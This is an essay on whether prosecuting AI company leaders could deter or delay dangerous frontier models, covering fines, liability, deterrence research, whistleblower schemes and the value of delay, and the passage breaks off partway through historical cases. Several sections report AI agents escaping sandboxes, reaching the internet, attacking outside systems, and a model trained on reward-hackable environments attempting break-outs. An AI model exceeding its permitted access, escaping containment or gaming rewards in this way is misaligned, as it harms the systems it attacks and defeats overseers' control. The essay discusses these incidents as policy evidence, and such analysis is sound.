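The penalties in the AI Kill Switch Act suggest how large a fine has to be to matter to a frontier developer. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), a company that defied such an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring up to $2 million a day.

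The higher figure comes to $7.3 billion a year. The bill would generally cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from their most advanced models, and a company at that minimum would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. But press reports in September 2026, based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. If they were right, OpenAI could defy a shutdown order for a year at a cost of about a tenth of its revenue. The penalty might still hurt, because AI companies also spend enormous sums. A leader who faced prison for defying the order would find it much easier to decide to obey.

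Executives can pass on much of their own financial risk too, but they cannot pass on a prison sentence. Companies commonly promise to pay their directors' legal costs and damages, and buy insurance to cover them, although the policies usually exclude deliberate crimes.

Fines and damages also deter less when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this the judgment-proof problem, and compares an AI catastrophe with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster of that size. The expected harm is $160 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on precautions that removed the risk, even though they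 would prevent $160 billion in expected harm.

The threat of prison can frighten a leader even if her company owns little. But this threat also has a limit. If risking a hundred deaths already carries a life sentence, the law cannot threaten a worse punishment for risking a million.

### Strict civil liability as an alternative

Legislators could instead make developers pay for the harm their models do, even if no one was at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would do this for catastrophes, such as one that killed at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. It would apply to developers that used more than about 10^26 operations in a training run, and they could not defend themselves by saying that the AI acted on its own.

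The bill's definition of a developer includes people who control a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over building and releasing models, so a chief executive might have to pay personally. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that copies of the model caused within five years. This would give its leaders a reason to keep the weights private.

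For accidents whose damages a company can afford to pay, strict civil liability is probably a better tool than prison. Victims wouldn't have to prove what the chief executive knew, so she would gain nothing by avoiding bad news. Strict liability would also apply when a leader is completely honest about the risks and goes ahead anyway, a case that fraud law doesn't cover.

Liability is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and that a case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. They also worry that the companies most confident in their models would be the most eager to release them, even if that confidence was irrational. Criminal offences that apply only once harm has occurred have the same weakness.

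Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* would deal with the judgment-proof problem by making the other frontier companies cover whatever damages the responsible company couldn't pay, with the riskiest paying most. Careful companies would sometimes pay for a reckless rival's mistake, but this would give them a reason to watch the rival and press it to be more careful. Friedman says the companies might also insure each other, as many large US law firms do. But ten companies worth $1 trillion each could not together pay for a $16 trillion disaster.

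### What research on ordinary crime suggests

Criminologists mostly agree that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, lists this first in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an earlier review by the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Nagin.

In his later review, Nagin picks out five convincing studies of imprisonment. One was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The threat of going to jail very soon, even briefly, gave them a powerful incentive to pay. Another looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.

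The other three found no clear effect. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun killings. Young people in Florida hardly changed their behaviour at 18, when they became liable to adult punishments. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by about five percentage points on average, but the amount of crime they reported committing did not clearly fall.

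Nagin concludes that making a long sentence longer deters few additional crimes, and possibly none. If executives respond in the same way, the right-hand column of the table is misleading, and a 20-year maximum would deter them little more than a five-year one. A chief executive would lose her job and reputation in the first year of prison, and a longer sentence would not add to those losses.

An AI leader could face a situation like the one in the experiment with unpaid fines. If a judge orders her company to switch off a model, and she will be jailed within days unless it obeys, the punishment is imminent, almost certain and easy to avoid. That threat would probably work better than the distant prospect of a long sentence after a trial.

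None of the five studies involved executives, who may be easier to deter than teenagers or armed criminals. Executives plan ahead, have lawyers to explain the law, and have a lot to lose from an arrest. But they can afford lawyers who make a conviction less likely.

### What happened when governments threatened executives

Evidence on corporate crime is thinner. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affected corporate offences such as price-fixing and pollution. Across 11 usable correlations between punitive sanctions and individuals' behaviour, all from studies that looked at a single point in time, the average was 0.03 (margin of error −0.08 to 0.14), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect deterrence. The average for companies was 0.08, which could also have been due to chance.

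Combining different kinds of measure, such as punishment and inspection, worked slightly better, with average correlations of about 0.1 for both individuals and companies. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies and likewise found that only combinations deterred corporate crime consistently.

The studies in these reviews covered many kinds of punishment, and their results are compatible with a modest effect, so prison may still deter executives. But studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, which suggests that part of the apparent effect isn't real.

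The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison, is a closer comparison. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied US companies' accounts from before and after the Act and found that managers came to rely less on accounting estimates to make earnings look better, and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions are usually legal and harder for auditors to challenge.

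The study can't separate the effect of the signature from the effects of the rest of the Act or the shock of the Enron and WorldCom scandals. But it suggests that leaders threatened with prison may pursue the same goal by legally safer means. A chief executive who feared a law with a computing threshold might train a model just below the threshold and make up the difference with better methods.

British bankers report clearer changes under the senior managers regime, which has made named people responsible for particular parts of a bank since 2016. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. In interviews for Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), several senior people in the industry described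 more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them, while others complained that managers called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves.

The regime achieved this with little formal enforcement. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little except as a signal. Prosecutors appear never to have used the offence of causing a bank to fail, which carries a prison sentence, so most of the change probably came from naming who was responsible and from the threat of fines and bans. However, the evidence is mostly bankers' descriptions of their own industry, and people tend to think they have become more responsible.

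South Korea has tried something closer to what supporters of prosecuting AI leaders want. Since January 2022, if a worker dies because the person running a business neglected a duty to prevent accidents, that person can go to prison for at least a year or pay a fine of up to 1 billion won. The law at first covered only large construction projects and businesses with at least 50 employees, so Park, Woo and Lee could compare changes in injury and death rates between businesses it covered and those it didn't, using national figures for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths attributable to the law, although rates of work-related disease fell in construction.

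The labour ministry also declined to credit the law with a fall in deaths in 2023, because the fall came from small workplaces that the law did not yet cover, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Construction deaths fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, according to Bizhankook's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, but the number of new building projects also dropped sharply.

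By the end of 2024, Korean courts had ruled in 31 cases and convicted in 29, but they suspended 23 of the prison sentences and imposed only four that were not suspended. The law is therefore a test of how bosses respond to a high chance of conviction with a low chance of prison. Two years is also a short time to change how an industry works.

The threat of prison might work better on AI leaders than on construction executives in one respect, because AI leaders normally approve major releases themselves, while a worker's fall from scaffolding can result from many small decisions by people the chief executive has never met. It might work worse in another, because AI developers have no precautions as dependable as the guard rails and helmets that builders know prevent deaths. Fear can more easily make a leader postpone a release than solve a problem her best researchers haven't solved.

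### Leaders who expect vast benefits or fear a rival

The threat of prison might deter leaders who want money, even if they expect their models to earn trillions of dollars. A founder with $10 billion has little use for another billion, and might give up half his fortune to avoid ten years in prison. Leaders who mainly want to cure diseases or transform civilisation are harder to deter, because they may think prison is a sacrifice worth making. But the law can still frighten the people they rely on, and a finance chief or head of engineering who doesn't share their vision could refuse to take part.

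Some leaders already think that AI could end in disaster. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk between 10% and 25%. Even a small chance of prison could stop a leader who isn't stopped by a substantial chance of catastrophe. If she thinks that rivals will build the same model anyway, stopping doesn't make her much safer from a catastrophe, but it does keep her out of prison, because her liability depends on her own actions rather than theirs.

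Leaders' belief that rivals will build powerful AI anyway may be the biggest obstacle to deterrence. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming whether he built them or not, and concluded that "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

Suppose waiting two months would cost a chief executive $500 million if her main rival went ahead, but only $10 million if the rival waited too. If she expects the rival to go ahead, the expected punishment has to exceed $500 million to deter her. If she believes the law will stop the rival, anything above $10 million is enough. So even a fairly modest punishment could hold both leaders back if they expect prosecutors to enforce the law, but a long sentence would deter neither if they don't take the law seriously. Rivals abroad would weaken the effect.

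In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, mocks the excuse that rivals would build the models anyway as "the counterfactual made me do it", and compares it with the defence of following orders. Elmore predicts that after a serious but survivable catastrophe the public would demand trials of the people responsible, even if they had broken no law. This threat is weak, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after they acted. Public anger might still make prosecutors more willing to use laws that were already in force, such as those against manslaughter. But leaders would have to think a catastrophe fairly likely before they worried about being prosecuted for it.

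A leader may also count on the government to protect her. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck company Nikola, before he began his four-year prison sentence for fraud. That October he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had already served four months for failing to maintain controls against money laundering. If the chief executive in the example puts her chance of prison at 30%, but then decides she has a 70% chance of a pardon before the sentence begins, her estimate falls to 9%. Presidents can't pardon state crimes, so a leader who expects a pardon would have more to fear from state prosecutors in California or Florida.

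### Concealment, resignations and scapegoats

The most dangerous side effect would be less honesty about risk. Safety teams may stop writing memos if those memos could help send the chief executive to prison. Van der Merwe and colleagues have the same concern about negligence lawsuits, which could discourage companies from investigating risks or recording what they find. Companies might also send test results through their lawyers to try to keep them confidential, or test less. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes Korean building sites where, two months after the new law took effect, staff were preparing paperwork to protect their boss.

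Leaders of AI companies already have some reason to keep quiet about losing control of their agents, since California's attorney general is using OpenAI's own reports of this against the company.

The law can reduce this problem by making it riskier for leaders to hide a danger than to report it. It could require developers to test for dangerous behaviour and report what they find, and make it a crime for leaders to prevent either. It could also count prompt reporting in a leader's favour. British bankers kept better records under the senior managers regime, probably because the records would help show that they had acted reasonably. In US aviation, pilots who quickly report an accidental violation to a confidential safety system can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI could protect people who report that a model escaped during testing, but not a leader who knowingly released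 a forbidden model.

Cautious people might also leave the top jobs to bolder ones. When the British regime began, some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought it had had little effect on recruitment, and did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". This is only partly reassuring, because those bankers had little reason to expect prison. An AI law that punished leaders who were not at fault could drive away the people who worry most about doing harm. Protecting leaders who took specified precautions would give such people less reason to leave, and reckless successors would still face prosecution.

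Companies can also shield their leaders by offering prosecutors someone junior. Garrett warns that senior managers may control the negotiations and let the blame fall on lower-level employees. Korea's law could allow something similar. The English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute defines the responsible officer as either the person who represents and supervises the business or one who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". Bizhankook reports that construction companies appointed chief safety officers around the time the law took effect. Many of them may have made sites safer, but a chief executive could also hope that her safety officer would go to prison in her place.

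An AI law could prevent this by requiring each developer to name, before a large training run, a leader with the power to stop it. That leader would remain liable even if she delegated the work. Prosecutors can also deny a company leniency unless it hands over what it knows about the individuals involved, a policy the US Justice Department announced in 2015.

Prosecutors might also choose their targets for political reasons. Most US state attorneys general are elected, and the president appoints the head of the Justice Department. A vague offence, such as developing AI recklessly, would let a government threaten a company that had criticised it and ignore the same conduct at a friendlier company. Leaders would then have a reason to spend money on political allies instead of on safety. Musk's company X has already called France's investigation of it politically motivated.

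Defendants who complain of selective prosecution rarely succeed in US courts. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who alleged racial bias to show that prosecutors had spared similar people before they could see the government's files. Clearly defined offences offer better protection. If two companies exceed the same computing threshold and prosecutors charge only one, anyone can see that and ask why. An independent prosecutor who had to publish reasons for dropping a case would also help. Some risk of selective prosecution would remain, which is a good argument for keeping the offences narrow.

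### Making violations harder to hide

If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, governments should concentrate on finding violations. The size of frontier projects makes this easier, because many employees could report one. Suppose 200 employees know about an illegal training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 18%. Small changes in employees' willingness to report violations can therefore greatly change a leader's chance of getting caught.

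Rewards could make people more willing to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI scheme would need its own fund, because a prison sentence raises no money. The rewards would have to be large, because an engineer with $20 million in company shares would give up a great deal by reporting her employer. The fund could discourage false accusations by paying only for evidence that led to a conviction or stopped an illegal run.

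Leniency for the first person to confess can work even when only a few people know about a crime. Under US antitrust law, the first company to report a price-fixing cartel can avoid prosecution, and so can its executives who cooperate. Each member therefore has a reason to confess before the others. Garrett notes that antitrust is one of the fields in which US prosecutors have made charging individuals a priority. If three executives of an AI company had agreed to hide a model's escape, each would have to worry that another was already talking to a prosecutor. The offer should exclude the leader who gave the order, or she could break the law and then avoid punishment by confessing once discovery looked likely.

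The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system called fine-insured bounties. The law sets a fine for each crime, and whoever proves that someone committed it collects the fine. Everyone must carry insurance that covers these fines, so the fine is paid even if the offender is poor. Insurers therefore have a reason to charge risky customers more and watch them closely. If the fine for an unlicensed training run were $1 billion, any engineer, data-centre worker or chip dealer who knew about one would have an enormous incentive to report it. The developer's insurer would probably want its own inspectors on site before the run began.

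Bounties that large would create new problems. An employee might encourage a violation, or let it grow worse, in order to collect. Others might plant evidence, or steal trade secrets while looking for evidence. Insurers might refuse to cover frontier developers at any price, which would in effect ban frontier development without a vote in any legislature. A developer rich enough to pay the premiums could treat them as another business expense. A more modest scheme would pay smaller bounties for evidence given to public prosecutors, exclude anyone who had encouraged the crime, and reserve prison for the leader who ordered it.

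## How prosecution could delay a model, and what a delay is worth

Slowing one developer delays a dangerous capability only until the next developer reaches it. Suppose three companies would reach such a capability on different dates: Alder in January 2028, Birch in April 2028 and Cedar in January 2029.

| Companies that slow down | Length of each company's delay | First to arrive | Delay to the frontier |
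|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 months | Birch, April 2028 | 3 months |
| Alder and Birch | 6 months | Alder, July 2028 | 6 months |
| Alder and Birch | 18 months | Cedar, January 2029 | 12 months |
| All three | 18 months | Alder, July 2029 | 18 months |

A law that frightens every developer can produce the result in the last row of the table. Prosecuting one company usually produces the result in the first row, unless leaders at other companies take it as a warning.

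### How a criminal case would reach the calendar

Prosecution could delay a model most directly by making an executive postpone work for fear of charges, and the time gained depends greatly on which work she postpones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) compares several kinds of delay, using a model of AI progress built by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If a company starts a pretraining run (the first major stage of training) six weeks late but continues its other research, the median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. But if companies always waited 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two months later.

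The estimates are very uncertain, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Researchers keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed, so the run starts late but uses better methods. Delaying researchers' access to the new model slows the research itself. If a leader postpones only the public release, the frontier is delayed even less, because her staff can use the model to help build its successor. To slow the frontier, an offence would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

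Fear of prosecution can also slow developers through the people who advise, insure or finance them. Lawyers might ask for another round of tests before they approve a training run, and directors might want an outside review. An extra check delays a model only if the company has to wait for it, so a three-week legal review that runs alongside three weeks of safety testing adds no delay. But law firms, insurers and investors often deal with several developers. If one prosecution changed what they asked of all of them, it could slow companies that had not been charged.

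Investors may have the most influence when a company needs their money. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing this must tell buyers about serious legal risks, and a charge against its chief executive could delay the sale and the data centres it would pay for.

Courts can slow a company even before a conviction. A US judge can order a defendant awaiting trial to stay away from possible witnesses. At an AI company, those might include most of the people she needs to talk to about a model. If a jury convicts her, the judge can also restrict her from related work during probation or supervision after prison. British courts can disqualify convicted directors for up to 15 years.

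A US federal court can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years, sometimes with a monitor who reports to the judge. A monitor who could veto training runs might cause a long delay, but monitors usually check that a business obeys the law while it keeps operating. The power company PG&E was on probation from 2017 to 2022 after one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. During that time its equipment started a wildfire, and it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Court supervision also applies only to the defendant, as would an injunction like the one Florida wants against OpenAI.

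Sending a leader to prison may not slow her company much if it can replace her. Changpeng Zhao resigned as chief executive of Binance when he pleaded guilty in November 2023. A colleague took over the same day, and Binance remained the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A new head of an AI company might be more cautious after seeing what happened to the last one, but the engineers would still know how to build the model.

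The engineers might not stay, however. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees can't overturn a prison sentence this way, but a team could still move to another company and resume its work there. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which eventually became a major competitor. Researchers who change employers slow the company they leave but speed up the one they join, so the frontier slows only if they leave the field or lose months of work in the move.

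### Why a few leaders matter so much

Deterring the heads of five AI companies could change when the next frontier model appears, because so few companies build such models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. He may be dismissing Google too soon, but adding Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still makes only five companies. Their leaders are well known, and American or British courts can reach them.

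Their largest projects are also hard to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at a site in its Stargate data-centre project, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At roughly $35,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.5 billion. If each needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site would use about as much electricity as 125,000 American homes. A project of that size leaves contracts, invoices and planning records, so prosecutors could establish who built it and who approved it.

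The small number of leaders also makes each exception important. If Cedar is in a country whose prosecutors leave it alone, deterring everyone at Alder and Birch delays the frontier by 12 months at most.

### The pauses of 2026

Large developers can stop important work for weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

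After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune (2026) reported, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold. The company restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra six days later.

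At about the same time, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026). It also stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on those models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, with a new system for spotting escape attempts.

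Anthropic had already slowed down once that year. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for about a month because flawed environments were appearing faster than staff could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to work such as security and stopped developing most new features.

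OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent another escape. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and on 20 September OpenAI began a second pause, which covered reinforcement learning and all internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed on 1 October.

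These companies paused because of escapes and failures in their own checks, not because of criminal law. No prosecutor had charged anyone over the incidents, and Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI was about a shooting. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

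The pauses are still useful evidence about whether a frightened leader could stop. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it paused again a month later. Some of the slowdown also outlasted the pauses, because monitoring its models' activity takes, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computation as the activity itself. But the longest stoppages lasted weeks and left much other research running. Two big rivals also slowed down at about the same time, which probably made slowing down easier for both. None of this proves that one company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

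In each case the company also decided for itself when to restart. A leader who could be prosecuted for restarting too soon would have a reason to wait for outside confirmation. In October two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the law had required the evaluators' approval, the September pause could easily have lasted longer than 11 days.

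### What people could do with more time

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people worried about extinction from AI were slow to consider delaying it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that society often holds back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking and vaccines against strep A. The US drug regulator barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Even minor obstacles can delay a technology by years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

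Grace also criticised the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses prosecution merely because its effects wouldn't last. But her examples only show that delay is possible. The strep A ban may well have led to many deaths, and Grace had no strong view on whether any particular way of slowing AI was a good idea.

The best-known argument for delay in 2026 came from Amodei (2026), an AI executive who might himself be imprisoned under such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He thought developers could greatly reduce the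 risk of disaster if they had "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable and used it to make them behave as intended. He would also use the time to test models, improve security and learn what goes on inside models.

Some of Anthropic's own research supports him. Its staff deliberately trained a capable model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. It had not behaved nearly as badly before the extra training. An experiment like this needs a model that can attack something, and it gives developers a specific problem to fix before the next training run.

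How much time they need is much less clear. In a later assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour that serious, and said the most worrying behaviour was still hard to detect in advance. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a delay of a few months would be useful mainly for repairing security and preparing for a longer delay.

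More time would also help lawmakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. Models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, or two terms of Congress. The Sanders bill was introduced only about three months before the end of the current Congress. An extra year might let legislators write clearer offences and train people to enforce them, if they wanted to.

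International agreement depends even more on what governments want. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Prosecuting its own most successful companies would send a stronger signal than giving speeches about safety. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is some progress but very far from an agreement to slow down.

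Amodei's case for extra time supports a rule that slows every leading developer much better than it supports a trial that slows one, and it is not an argument for prosecuting AI leaders. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies and coordinating the pace of development, and Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Coordination would also protect his company's commercial position, whereas a prosecution might ruin it.

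### The price of waiting

Delaying powerful models could lead to more deaths. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about six million more deaths.

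The same arithmetic can favour waiting. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average. At 0.075 percentage points, the lives saved would equal those lost by waiting for cures. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and that a year of safety research would reduce it appreciably, should accept the delay, while someone worried mainly about more computer crime should probably want the cures sooner. Narrower rules could reduce the harm from delay, for example by letting medical research continue with existing models. But finding a cure might take a frontier model, and a limit on computation would restrict medical research along with everything else.

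Delay could also hand the lead to people who care less about safety. Grace lists this among the main objections to slowing down, since the pressure to slow down would fall hardest on American companies and on the most careful ones. Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause if its models became too capable to control. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a blog post about how governments would respond to an AI disaster, feared that new projects would appear abroad or in secret after the leading ones closed. In that case, safe AI would be less likely despite the extra time.

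Whether that happens depends partly on whom prosecutors charge. Charging a leading company for ignoring warnings and letting AI agents break into a hospital would help more careful companies gain ground, whereas charging whichever company published the most about its own failures would help more secretive ones. A conduct offence that applied equally to every American developer would leave their order roughly unchanged, though companies abroad would catch up. A leading company's fear of those rivals may also be partly self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence leads others to race too.

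A country that slows only its own developers stays ahead only if the delay is shorter than its lead. If American developers are a year ahead of Chinese ones, they would still be ahead after a six-month delay but not after a two-year one. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would make a longer delay safer. Lifland believes the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety research needs, so he wants an international deal. Prosecution in one country could therefore delay a model by some months at a tolerable risk, but hardly by a decade.

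Another objection is that companies would accumulate computing power during a delay. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and a law freezes its size for one year while companies keep buying chips. When the freeze ends, they can immediately start a run four times as large, the size they would have reached by then without the freeze. Later models would arrive roughly on schedule, and researchers would have missed the chance to learn from the smaller ones in between.

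This is a serious problem for a short freeze that ends on a known date. It is less serious if the law lasts, because companies won't spend billions on chips they may never be allowed to use. Engineers also need practice to run very large clusters, so a sudden fourfold jump might go badly. Regulators could make the jump smaller by raising the limit in steps. Fear of prosecution has no fixed end date, which makes stockpiling riskier, but an executive who expected the next president to drop the cases might stockpile anyway.

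The value of a delay also depends on its timing. Grace mentions the view that safety work is best done just before developers build a dangerous system, when researchers have something close to it to study. Amodei made a version of this argument against a pause in 2023. Criminal trials are hard to time that way. A case that began after an incident in 2026 might reach a jury in 2028, and the leader's defence might distract her when her attention to safety was most valuable. A conduct offence can be timed better if it takes effect only once models show dangerous abilities in specified tests.

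Finally, a company might waste the time. Engineers used the 2026 pauses to find and repair real weaknesses, which is encouraging, but those companies had chosen to stop and wanted to fix what had gone wrong. A company that stopped because its chief executive feared arrest might put its best people to work on her defence, or spend the months preparing a larger training run to start once the legal danger had passed. The law could make wasted time less likely by tying the restart to results. Drawing on OpenAI's September tests, a court or regulator might require that agents try to escape, that outsiders check the repairs, and that training resume only once the agents fail to escape.

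## What prosecuting the makers did to the spread of other technologies

No AI leader appears to have faced charges over a model, so the best evidence about what a prosecution would do comes from other technologies. States have pursued the makers of an encryption program, a file-sharing site, a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments and the first gene-edited babies. Encryption and file-sharing spread anyway. Use of the cryptocurrency tool collapsed and stayed low for more than two years, and no other team announced a gene-edited baby in the seven years after the first. But sanctions, licensing rules and professional disapproval often applied at the same time, and may have had more effect than the prosecutions.

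### PGP and the export rules

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. At the time, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1993 customs investigators told Zimmermann that he was under criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

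The investigation began too late to stop the program. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand had already helped write a much better second version, which came out in September 1992. Nobody kept a reliable count of users, but the investigation didn't visibly slow the spread of copies, which is the best measure available. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. Developers abroad also made their own encryption products. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 foreign countries in 1999.

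The export rules had much more effect on companies. Netscape and Microsoft sold web browsers around the world and had a lot to lose, so for years they gave most foreign customers a version with weak encryption. Its 40-bit keys had about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using idle computers. The United States largely lifted the restrictions in January 2000. The licensing system therefore delayed strong encryption in ordinary products abroad by several years, although anyone who badly wanted it could download PGP.

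Few people wanted PGP badly enough to put up with how hard it was to use. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Only four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Encrypted messaging became common only when apps encrypted messages automatically, as WhatsApp did for a billion users in 2016. PGP's small following is therefore poor evidence that the investigation frightened anyone.

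### The Pirate Bay

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website founded in 2003, helped people find films, music and software to copy from one another. It stored small files that told a user's computer where to look for this material, but not the material itself. Police seized its servers in May 2006, and it was back online within three days.

In April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men of helping users of The Pirate Bay to infringe copyright, and sentenced each to a year in prison. Fredrik Neij, Gottfrid Svartholm Warg and Peter Sunde ran the site, and Carl Lundström was a businessman who had supported it. An appeal court later cut three of the sentences to between four and ten months. By the end of 2014 all three operators had spent time in prison.

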